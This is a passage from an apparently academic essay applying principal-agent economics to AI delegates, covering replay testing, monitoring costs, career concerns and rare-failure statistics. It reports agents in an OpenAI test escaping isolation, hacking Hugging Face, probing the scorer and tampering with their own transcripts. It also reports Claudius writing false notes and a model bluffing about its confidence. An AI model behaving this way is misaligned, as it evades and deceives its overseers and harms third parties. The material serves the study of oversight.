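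The same method would test an explanation that Anthropic and Andon Labs gave the newspaper. They said Claudius might have failed because its context window had filled up and the model lost track of its goals among the later messages. If that is right, a replay with the same forged documents and a much shorter history should produce fewer concessions. If concessions are just as frequent, the documents were enough to cause them without the long history.

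### How exact a replay is

Besides the conversation, a replay of this kind needs the delegate's notes as they stood at that moment and the search results and stock figures its tools returned, since a new web search may bring up different prices. It also needs the same model, which the provider may since have withdrawn or changed.

Even with all of that in place, the output can vary, mostly because the model samples its words. Some variation remains when the operator turns sampling off so that the model always picks the most likely word. A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can affect the total. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A provider's computers process many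 customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in the total can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured the effect. The lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote the calculations so that the result no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

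This matters little to a shop owner who wants to know how often the delegate concedes, because the original run was subject to the same noise as the replays. It matters more when a provider denies that its model produced a logged order. A replay that gives a different order doesn't show whether the denial is true, unless the provider runs the model in the slower, exact manner.

### The Hugging Face incident

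In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents running several of its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Many got round both restrictions, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the records: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a message board they had made themselves, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a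 model works through a problem before it acts.

These records settled much of what happened, in far more detail than an employer could expect when investigating hundreds of human conspirators. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point worked on assignments that came directly or indirectly from one coordinating agent. Most of the trouble started with tasks that could not be done. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

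It took OpenAI much longer to learn that the agents were its own. They broke into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July an OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity inside the company's network. OpenAI connected this with Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in, and said so publicly the next day. Willison (2026) reconstructs the events in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. By his account, the company found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they were already revoked.

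The accounts differ on the agents' motive. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. On 26 August, OpenAI also described attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues concluded the same day that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less by stealing answers.

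The order of events supports their reading, at least for the attack itself. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had a general method for producing the answers. They went on for days because they had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would also check how they had reached each answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the effort could not have raised their scores. OpenAI describes this mistake too, and the two accounts may differ mainly in which stage they emphasise. Still, "seemed" is the right word, because the investigators were relying on what the models wrote before acting, and Rauba and colleagues cite research showing that a chain of thought may not give the real reasons for a decision.

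Earlier causes also have to be inferred. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the testing environment had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced them. It says only that this may have contributed to what the model did in July. Its response included locking away that model's weights, isolating agents more strictly, adding training aimed at such behaviour and using more computing power for monitoring. As with the shop, the remedy included no payments or fines for the agents.

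### The cost of reading

Rauba and colleagues would not be surprised by the nine days. They start from the fact that a delegate comes across information in its work that does not automatically reach the principal. To be fully informed, the principal would have to receive and process every tool call, every document and all the reasoning. A human principal runs out of time, and she has no reason to check the work if checking takes longer than doing it. An AI principal can spend longer checking, but its context window is limited and language models tend to lose information in long texts. Some relevant information therefore stays unobserved "at the time", as they put it, which leaves room for hidden action.

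They also answer the objection that better technology will let AI systems observe each other completely. They argue that monitoring will remain costly, and that if it cost nothing, there would be little reason to delegate.

The investigation supports them on cost. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. That is about $300 per transcript, though the sum also covered experiments and analysis of the board. They still could not read everything themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Their report appeared more than six weeks after the break-in.

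That was the cost of reconstructing the whole incident, but finding out that something is wrong costs far less. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, the 700 attackers were 3.5 per cent of the total, and a random sample of 100 transcripts would have included at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.965¹⁰⁰, or about 97 per cent. At $300 each, reading those 100 would have cost about $30,000. Sampling is much less reliable when misconduct is rare. A single attacker among 20,000 would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of being in the sample. Holmström's rare checks do not solve this, because they depend on a penalty that deters the agent.

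Samples also have to be read in time to act on them. Reading one on 11 July might have stopped the attack, but a month later it would have been too late. According to OpenAI's August technical report (OpenAI, 2026), the safeguards it uses on its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own claim, made with hindsight. If it is right, OpenAI already had adequate safeguards but was not using them on these agents.

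So the argument from cost seems right about continuous and complete observation, but too strong as a general claim about delegation, because checking work often takes much less time than doing it. The pump firm can read eight quotations in a few minutes, although collecting them took its delegate several days of correspondence. Delegating saves the firm that correspondence, and would still save it if reading the log took no effort.

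### Unrecorded, unread and misunderstood

A principal can be unaware of an agent's action because no record of it exists, because nobody read the record, or because somebody read it and didn't understand what it meant. Only the first case is hidden action in the strict sense, since in the other two the principal already has the evidence.

Some actions in both cases went unrecorded. The newsroom's shop had no sensors or locks and relied on its customers' honesty, so a log of Claudius's messages could not show who had taken what. In the Hugging Face case, a small fraction of the agents' communication was missing from the data the investigators received. More seriously, agents had tampered with their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated showed, in places, one command where the agent had run another.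 All the instances they saw were small in scale. But the agent in Holmström's model cannot alter the perfect record, and a log meets that standard only if a system the agent cannot tamper with writes it.

Claudius also put false information in its record, apparently without any purpose. Around 1 April 2025 it claimed to be a human who would deliver products in a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff, at which it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe this as an April Fool's joke. The meeting never took place. The explanation is plausible from the notes alone, but a reader with the complete log could check that no such meeting appears in it.

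In the Hugging Face incident, it is hard to tell failures to read the records from failures to understand them. In late May, seven weeks before the attack, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The people who led the response to a related security problem on 5 July did not know that the board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. More logging would not have helped, since the signs were already on record and one team had seen them. Before OpenAI later re-examined its training runs with automatic monitors, it adjusted the monitors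 to catch the behaviour it now knew to look for.

Kolt argues that monitoring might not be effective for AI agents, which make decisions that nobody can interpret and work at unprecedented speed and scale. Records go unread because agents work so fast and at such scale. But reading every line still wouldn't make their decisions interpretable, because a log shows what a model received and did but not what it knows.

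In the case of the onion contract, for example, the log shows that Claudius and its chief executive were ready to go ahead with an illegal deal, and that Cash apologised and cancelled it after hearing of the law. It does not show whether the model had learned about the Onion Futures Act in training and failed to apply it, or had never learned about it. The owner can find out a good deal by asking the model, in various wordings, whether such a contract is lawful. If most of the answers mention the ban, the model had learned about it, and an instruction to check the law before signing might be enough. If none do, the model may need a legal database or a lawyer, although a different wording might still have produced the right answer.

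Investigators of a serious incident face a harder question of the same kind. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish, among other things, whether the agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. Those circumstances never arose, so none of the 1,300 transcripts contains the answer, and investigators have to query the agent.

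## An adviser whose recommendations are watched

Holmström's repairman works under a contract that ties his pay to what the firm can observe. Many other agents earn a fixed salary and work carefully because good results will get them a better job later, a motive economists call career concerns. Watching the actions of such an agent can lead to worse decisions and also leave the principal knowing less about the agent's ability. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) shows when this happens.

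### Working for a reputation

*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) sets out the standard model of career concerns. A manager's output in each period is the sum of his ability, his effort and luck. Neither the manager nor employers know his ability, and employers cannot make pay depend on output. They pay each period's wage in advance and set it equal to the output they expect, so a good result in one period raises the next period's wage.

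Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, give a version with two periods. Effort a costs the manager ψ(a), he values a unit of next period's wage at δ, and in equilibrium

ψ′(a) = δ · V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of ability and N the variance of luck. Efficient effort would make the marginal cost ψ′(a) equal to 1. If δ = 1, V = N and effort costs a²/2, the manager supplies 1/2 where 1 would be efficient. He fools nobody, because employers know how hard a manager in his position works and allow for it. But if he worked less, they would mistake the lower output for lower ability. In Holmström's version with many periods, employers gradually learn his ability from his results, and his effort falls towards zero. A career therefore disciplines an agent only while his type is at least partly hidden. Holmström gets lasting effort by letting ability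 drift, so that employers always have something new to learn.

Dewatripont and colleagues asked whether the informativeness principle holds when the reward is a reputation, and found that only half of it does. A signal that adds no information about effort to what employers already see leaves the manager's incentives unchanged, as the principle predicts. But a signal that does add such information, and so would be valuable in a contract, has no effect on career incentives if it leaves the estimate of talent unchanged, because talent is all that employers will pay for later.

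More information can even reduce effort. In one of their examples, a student's grade is his talent, which is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5, plus 1 if he works. He does not know his talent, the disutility of work is between 1/3 and 2/3, and his reward is the talent that employers expect him to have. If employers see the exact grade, work helps only a student of talent 0, whom they then mistake for a 1. The expected gain is 1/3, so he does not work. If employers see only whether the grade is at least 1, and all students work, they all pass and employers credit each with the average talent of 2. A student who shirks has a 1/3 chance of failing and being credited with 0, an expected loss of 2/3, so he works. However, employers no longer find out who is talented.

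### Why every adviser says A

An adviser is useful for what he knows, but he may keep it to himself. Suppose the pump firm hires a human adviser to say which of two bearing suppliers, A or B, will be more reliable. Everyone initially puts the probability that it will be A at 0.7. The adviser studies both suppliers and forms a private view, his signal. Half of all advisers are able and always get a correct signal, while the other half get a correct signal half the time. No adviser knows which kind he is, and each wants the firm to think he is able.

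Advisers who follow their signals are right with probability 0.75. The signal is worth following even when it contradicts the common expectation, because when it points to B, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.4, B is the better supplier with probability 0.225/0.4 = 0.5625.

The firm may instead see the recommendation but not how the supplier turns out, perhaps because the bearings take years to wear. If advisers followed their signals, able ones would recommend A 70 per cent of the time and less able ones 50 per cent. The firm would then put the probability that the adviser is able at 0.35/0.6 = 0.583 after hearing A and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 after hearing B. An adviser whose signal points to B would therefore do better to recommend A. Once all advisers recommend A, they are right with probability 0.70 instead of 0.75. The firm also learns nothing about their ability,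 so its estimate stays at 0.5.

Partial honesty does not survive either. Let advisers say A with probability s after a signal for A and t after a signal for B. Able advisers then say A with probability 0.7s + 0.3t, and the rest with probability 0.5s + 0.5t. Unless s equals t, one recommendation earns a better reputation than the other and everybody makes it. If s does equal t, the advice has nothing to do with the signal. (Everybody saying B is also an equilibrium, if the firm takes anyone who says A to be a poor adviser. Prat compares the best equilibria for the principal.)

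Honest advice returns once the firm also sees how the suppliers turn out. A correct recommendation then raises the adviser's reputation to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. A wrong one, which an able adviser never gives, lowers it to zero. For an adviser with a signal for B, facing a firm that expects honest advice, the expected reputations are:

| What the firm sees | If he says A | If he says B |
|---|---|---|
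| Only the recommendation | 0.583 | 0.375 |
| The recommendation and the outcome | 0.292 | 0.375 |

This works only if the firm sees outcomes fairly often. If it learns the outcome with probability r, the adviser's expected payoff from saying A is 0.583 − 0.292r, so he is honest only if r is at least 5/7.

A firm that learns fewer outcomes can restore the adviser's honesty by looking at fewer of his recommendations. Prat proves that the more often the principal learns outcomes, the more often it can observe actions without undermining honesty. In this example, if half the outcomes become known, whoever judges the adviser should see no more than 40 per cent of his recommendations, picked at random. The firm's engineers could hear all of his advice, provided the manager who decides on his next contract saw only that sample.

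### When seeing the outcome is not enough

In Prat's main model, the principal always sees the outcome, and Prat asks whether she should also see the action. For example, suppose a single supplier is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Half of the advisers are again able, and they always recognise a sound supplier but can only guess about an unsound one. The other advisers can only guess in both cases.

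If advisers reported honestly, they would be right with probability 5/8. But an able adviser never calls a sound supplier unsound, so anyone who does loses his whole reputation. When the supplier turns out to be unsound, both kinds of adviser were guessing, and the firm's estimate of his ability stays at 1/2 whatever he said. An adviser who believes a supplier is unsound therefore risks nothing by calling it sound, and gains if it is. So all advisers call every supplier sound, and their accuracy falls to 1/2. If the firm saw only whether the advice was right, each adviser would try to be right and would report honestly.

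Prat's general condition covers both examples. Label the two states 1 and 0 so that a signal of 1 is the better news about the agent's ability, and let p be the probability of state 1. When the principal sees both action and outcome, honest behaviour is an equilibrium if and only if

p/(1 − p) · Q₀/Q₁ ≤ (b₀ − g₀)/(g₁ − b₁).

Here g₁ and g₀ are the probabilities that an able agent gets signal 1 in state 1 and in state 0, b₁ and b₀ are the same probabilities for a less able agent, and Q₁ and Q₀ are the averages across agents. The right side compares how much ability helps in state 0 with how much it helps in state 1. For the choice between A and B, the left side is 0.78 and the right side is 1, so the condition holds. For the sound or unsound supplier, the right side is zero because ability doesn't help when the supplier is unsound. Honest advice would return in the supplier case if able advisers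 recognised at least three-quarters of unsound suppliers.

If the condition holds, the principal should watch the agent, since he behaves as he would unwatched and she learns more about him. If it fails, she should commit to not watching. That commitment is hard to keep, because she always gains by looking once the agent has acted. She would gain most when one action is much better evidence of ability than the other, which is also when agents are most tempted to choose that action just to appear able.

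Prat's evidence from practice is suggestive at best. A 1992 comparison found that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although professional investors monitor pension funds closely and discuss strategy with their managers. Investors in mutual funds mostly look at yearly returns. This fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways. Prat also cites Sweden's freedom of information act, which gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has implemented it, when its consequences start to show.

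### A policy has no career, but training can supply one

The human adviser can recommend A even when his signal favors B, because nobody else sees the signal. An AI delegate's log holds the documents behind its advice but not how the model interpreted them. To find that out, the firm can replay the case with increasingly strong evidence for B. If the delegate recommends A every time, it is a conformist. The firm can also test the delegate on old cases with known outcomes. An adviser who guesses has less than one chance in a thousand of getting ten such cases right, but a model may get them right because it saw the outcomes in training.

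A fixed policy also has no career concerns. Its weights stay the same whatever the firm thinks of it, so the firm can read every recommendation without making the next one more conformist. This no longer holds if somebody uses those readings to train the model. Suppose the provider has people grade recommendations before the outcomes are known, and they score each one at the ability it suggests, 0.583 for A and 0.375 for B. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so it would push the policy towards A regardless of the evidence, even if nobody intended this and the model had no reputational motive. Grades based on outcomes would push it towards following the evidence.

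Customers who choose between models can have the same effect more slowly. Zhang and colleagues observe that models already have reputations, based on benchmark scores and word of mouth, that affect how much people use them. The principal's problem of not looking therefore becomes the provider's problem too, because the provider has to avoid using advice to train or sell the model until someone has checked that advice against outcomes.

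A policy can still respond to a reputation that it reads about in its input. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated markets in which four experts sold treatments to four consumers for 16 rounds, with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 playing every part. An expert knew whether a consumer's problem was large or small, and could profit by selling a cheap treatment that would not solve a large one. In some markets, consumers could recognise experts they had dealt with before. Being recognisable had small and inconsistent effects on experts' honesty, whereas reputation has had steadier benefits in experiments with people. Instructions to care about fairness or total welfare made far more difference. The weak effect of reputation is less surprising given that everyone knew which round was the last, since standard theory predicts that reputation will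 not restrain self-interested experts under that condition.

### Bluffing about confidence

An AI agent may also report how confident it is, and a user may rely on that report when deciding whether to delegate a task. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this decision. The user can do a task herself at a cost of 0.50 or pay the agent 0.10 to try it, and success is worth 1. The agent knows whether its chance of success is 0.85 or 0.15 and reports one of the two. The user gains by delegating if she believes the agent's chance of success is above 0.60. She does not know how able the agent is or whether it is honest, and she sees how well it does only if she delegates.

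In the two-round version, honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a report of 0.85 to bad luck, so the agent would lose nothing by bluffing. The agent can also avoid a damaging failure by reporting low confidence, because the user will then do the task herself. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (2025) finds a related effect when an expert recommends either a risky option or a safe one that reveals nothing about him. The better his reputation, the stronger the evidence he needs before he recommends the risky option.

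Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with published weights, in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success. In about 4,000 trials, it reported 0.85 on 98 per cent of the easy tasks and on 56 per cent of the hard ones, where its true chance was 0.15. If an agent bluffed at that rate and only one in five of its tasks were easy, it would succeed on about 36 per cent of the tasks for which it reported 0.85.

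The calculated loss to a user who took the reports at face value is 68 per cent of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew the agent's habits, she would recover less than a third of that loss, because she still could not tell which confident reports were bluffs.

The prompt described the model as strategic, explained that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and told it to maximise its fees. The 56 per cent therefore does not measure how often the model would bluff without those instructions. Arghal and colleagues think training can produce the same policy without such a prompt, and cite earlier work in which training on human feedback led to flattery and manipulation.

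Their second experiment is closer to what a firm could do with its own delegate. The same model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions both when asked directly and inside the game, and it had to estimate its chance of being right.

| | Asked directly | Inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus that on wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
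| Accuracy when it reported 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

A log of the game alone would contain the model's inflated confidence but not the figure it gives when no fee depends on the answer. The firm can get that figure by asking the same question without the fee, provided the model does not recognise the question as a test and bluff only on the job.

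## A purchasing agent that passes every test

The pump firm wants to let its buying delegate place orders unsupervised, and first tests it on 3,000 sets of quotations. The delegate picks the right supplier every time. Suppose it is one of two types. A sound delegate always chooses on the merits. An unsound one does so on most inputs, but on the remaining fraction p it favours a supplier called Kessler. Before the tests, the firm put the chance that its delegate was unsound at 10 per cent. How far 3,000 clean results should lower that figure depends on p.

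### What clean tests rule out

Suppose the firm draws its test inputs independently from the same source as the real ones. An unsound delegate that fails each test with probability p then passes n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 per cent, it has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100 tests and less than one chance in ten trillion of passing 3,000.

The firm does not know p, but it can ask which values of p would make a clean record unlikely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

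p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this a 95 per cent upper bound. After 3,000 clean tests it is 0.1 per cent, which means that a delegate with a larger p would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. The bound does not give the probability that the delegate is sound. For that the firm needs its starting estimate u, here 10 per cent, and Bayes' rule:

P(unsound | n clean tests) = u(1 − p)ⁿ / [u(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − u].

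| Share of inputs on which an unsound delegate favours Kessler | Chance that it passes 3,000 tests | Probability that the delegate is unsound, after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.55% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 7.6% |
| One in a million | 99.7% | 9.97% |

The tests rule out the delegate in the first row but provide almost no evidence about the one in the last row. To bound p at one in a million, the firm would need about three million clean tests.

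A single firm might not care about this risk. If its delegate reads 100 emails a month, it reads 12,000 in ten years, and at one in a million per email, the chance of even one favoured order in that time is 1.2 per cent. A provider whose model serves 100,000 such firms should expect about 1,200 favoured orders over the same period. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model often receives orders of magnitude more queries in use than in testing, so tests can miss failures even when both sets of queries come from the same distribution. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), low-probability events become certainties at a large enough scale.

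### The same arithmetic in aircraft software

Engineers met this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Butler and Finelli of NASA noted in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that software is correct or incorrect from the start, unlike a machine part, which wears out. Its failures look random only because its inputs arrive at random. The same is true of a delegate with a fixed policy. Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 10¹⁰ hours on average, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

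Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the question in Bayesian form. Suppose an observer who starts with no view about the failure rate watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t),

so the odds are even that it will last as long again. Counting in inputs, 3,000 clean tests would give such an observer even odds on the next 3,000 orders. Someone who needs a typical time to failure of a million hours, and will test for only a thousand, has to believe in the million hours almost from the start.

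These odds are much worse than the firm's own because the starting beliefs differ. Before any test, the firm was 90 per cent sure that p was exactly zero, meaning that the delegate would never favour Kessler. Littlewood and Strigini's observer spreads his belief over all possible failure rates and gives zero no special weight. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini called the chance of a flawless program its "probability of perfection" and argued that good development practice is evidence of perfection, not of any particular non-zero failure rate.

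The firm's 90 per cent must therefore come from something other than the tests, such as the provider's record. If all n of a maker's products so far have turned out well, and the firm started with no view about the maker, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will too at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight sound models in a row would give 90 per cent. But the formula assumes that the ninth model resembles the first eight, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. A firm would also rarely know that the first eight were sound, only that nobody had found a problem with them.

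Repairing the faults that tests find does not solve the problem. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so each repair improves reliability less than the last. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so tests passed before the repair are weaker evidence about the repaired program. The same applies when a provider retrains its model to fix a failure, because retraining can change any part of the policy.

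*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) starts from the more realistic case in which testing does reveal failures, and tries to bound the probability that the next input will reveal an unseen kind of failure. Under one of its definitions, a failure is unseen if existing safeguards would not deal with it. If the firm already blocks any order above the lowest comparable quotation, a favour hidden in the delivery terms would count as unseen, but another overpriced order from Kessler would not.

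### Would a second delegate help?

The firm could run two delegates built on different models and block any order on which they disagree. If each independently favoured Kessler on 0.1 per cent of inputs, both would do so on one input in a million. Each delegate would need only 3,000 clean tests.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are hard for everyone, even programmers who work separately, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Two language models trained on much the same text might well share weaknesses, as the shopkeeper Claudius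 did with the model acting as its chief executive.

Two delegates may still be better than one, but the firm can confirm a joint failure rate of one in a million only by testing the pair together, which again takes three million tests. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing systems so that they don't need such a low rate. British guidelines for nuclear plants told engineers never to assume that safety software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which in practice means adding separate safeguards. If the firm has a person approve any order above the lowest comparable quotation, it can tolerate a much larger p.

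### Running three million tests

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception to the infeasibility claimed in their title. Testers can run enough inputs if a system receives few of them in service and each test is fast. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from about a million years to 16 days. They thought this exception was of little use for flight control, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

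A purchasing delegate fits the exception well. If one test takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies of the model can run three million tests in a little over eight hours. A person who spent one minute judging each result would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible and had shifted doubt to the test equipment and the procedure that decides whether each answer is right. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit on the failure rate that testing can establish, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The lowest rate that can be established depends on the system and on how much testing somebody will pay for.

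The firm would have to automate the judging, and the kind of mistakes the automatic judge makes would matter more than the number. If it misses one bad order in ten at random, the firm needs about 11 per cent more tests. If it checks only price, it will never detect a delegate that accepts late delivery from Kessler, however many tests the firm runs. False alarms add work, and a rate of one in a thousand would mean 3,000 orders for a person to read.

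The firm also needs three million realistic inputs, and it may have kept only a few thousand old quotations. It could have another language model write the rest, but then the tests would sample the emails that model generates, which may differ from those suppliers send. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one user's site to another, and that nobody knew how to use a reliability figure from one environment to calculate the figure for another. These problems arise even when nobody has planted a trigger and the model cannot tell a test from a real order.

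### Getting more out of each run

Several recent methods estimate rare failures without waiting for them to happen. One approach breaks a rare event into steps that are less rare. Suppose a favoured order has a probability of one in a million, and a run must pass through six stages to reach it, with one run in ten getting through each stage. Then 1,000 runs at each stage give a usable estimate, for a total of 6,000 runs instead of several million.

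*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies this to text as the model writes it. The method periodically compares the unfinished answers and shifts sampling towards those that look more likely to end in the failure. It estimates that likelihood from the model's internal activity, so it needs white-box access, which a customer seldom has. It also needs some warning in the unfinished text. A delegate that gradually reasons its way to choosing Kessler gives such a warning, but one that behaves normally until it receives an unusual phrase does not, because the rare event is then the phrase appearing in the input.

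A different approach measures the chance of failure at each query separately and then predicts the worst case among future queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) did this with 7,725 queries, made by paraphrasing each of 309 queries 25 times. Estimates from a random 30 per cent of them reliably predicted how bad the worst of the others would be. This was easier than the firm's problem, because a random split puts paraphrases of the same query in both groups, and the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first. The firm wants to use a few thousand tests to predict the worst failure over years of letters from suppliers it has not met.

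### One bad order, and all the good ones

A single bad order is far more informative than a single good one. A sound delegate by definition never favours Kessler, so one order that does raises the probability that the delegate is unsound to 100 per cent, whether the firm started at 10 per cent or at one in a million. In practice, the firm first has to check that the order was bad and replay the decision to confirm that the delegate was responsible. Even two orders favouring Kessler in 100 replays are enough to confirm the delegate's responsibility.

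No comparable result can establish that the delegate is sound, which is Dijkstra's point about testing. With a typical vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible inputs of 100 tokens, the length of a short email. Three million tests would cover about one part in 10⁴⁶³ of them. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but a supplier could still send one, and the delegate would read it.

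Engineers in other fields manage with few tests because they can reason from one case to others. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 20. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this reasoning doesn't work for software, because software failures come from specific combinations of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress. Language models are an intermediate case. Training teaches them to treat similar inputs alike, so a clean result on one quotation is some evidence about the next. But as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* notes, training works by reducing the average error, which very rare inputs barely affect.

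### When the list of inputs is short

The firm can run the model on every version of the supplier form that has only 10,000 possible versions. If it switches off random sampling and makes the calculations exactly repeatable, each version has one answer, and 10,000 runs reveal the delegate's entire type. The firm then needs neither the prior nor the 3/n bound. It could even save the answers in a table, have its buyers check the ones that look odd, and place its orders from the table without running the model again.

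With sampling left on, the firm needs many more runs. Suppose it wants at most a 5 per cent chance of overlooking any form on which the delegate favours Kessler one time in a thousand. Because it could miss this on any of the 10,000 forms, it needs about 12,200 runs per form, or 122 million in all.

Memory also increases the number of possible inputs. If the delegate remembers the previous form, its answer may depend on both forms, and there are 100 million ordered pairs. With three forms there are a trillion sequences. The firm should therefore start each job with a fresh copy of the delegate. It should also leave out any "further remarks" box, because a single free-text field would bring the number of possible inputs back to 10⁴⁷⁰.

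### Which observations are evidence about the type

Holmström's test for whether a signal is informative concerned an agent's effort, but the same algebra applies to the agent's type. The derivation below starts from the definition of a policy and is not a published result.

With π for the policy and hₜ for the history, as before, the probability of a log is a product of two kinds of factor,

P(log; π) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) · ∏ₜ e(oₜ | earlier entries),

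where e is the probability that suppliers and software tools send the delegate a given input. Only the first kind contains the policy. Now let y be how the deals turned out, such as how long the bearings lasted. Once the firm knows what the delegate ordered and from whom, y depends on the bearings and on luck, so

f(log, y; π) = g(y | log) · P(log; π).

This split is the same one that made a signal worthless in Holmström's model, except that it applies to the policy instead of effort. Given the log, the outcomes of the deals give no further information about the policy.

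Outcomes may still show that an action was bad. If Kessler's bearings fail after six months, the firm learns that it should not buy from Kessler. But the firm learns nothing new about what the delegate will order the next time it sees the same quotations, because the log already contained the delegate's choice. Queries help the firm predict which actions the delegate will take, and the firm can use what it has learned from outcomes to judge whether those actions are sound.

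The derivation assumes that the log is complete and that the people who write to the delegate know no more about its policy than the firm does. If Kessler has discovered that the delegate favours it, Kessler can raise its prices. The factor e then depends on π, and a run of high quotations from one supplier is evidence about the delegate even before it has chosen a supplier.

Repeating a query that always gets the same answer also adds nothing, but for a simpler reason. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) distinguishes two ways one experiment can make another useless. The first result may determine the second, as when a deterministic model answers the same question twice. Or the second result may be new but irrelevant to every decision that depends on the unknown state, as random noise is. How long the bearings last is an example of the second case when the unknown state is the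 policy. The log does not reveal it in advance, but what remains unknown about it is unrelated to the policy.

Repeating an input does give information if the model samples its answers, but new inputs are better for catching an unsound delegate. Suppose one plan runs 3,000 different inputs once each, and another runs 300 inputs ten times each. If the delegate always favours Kessler on 0.1 per cent of inputs and never on the rest, the first plan has a 95 per cent chance of catching it and the second has a 26 per cent chance. If the delegate has a 0.1 per cent chance of favouring Kessler on every input, the two plans do equally well. The second plan is never better for catching an unsound delegate, but the forecasting methods need repeats to measure the risk at each query.

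### Deciding whether to deploy

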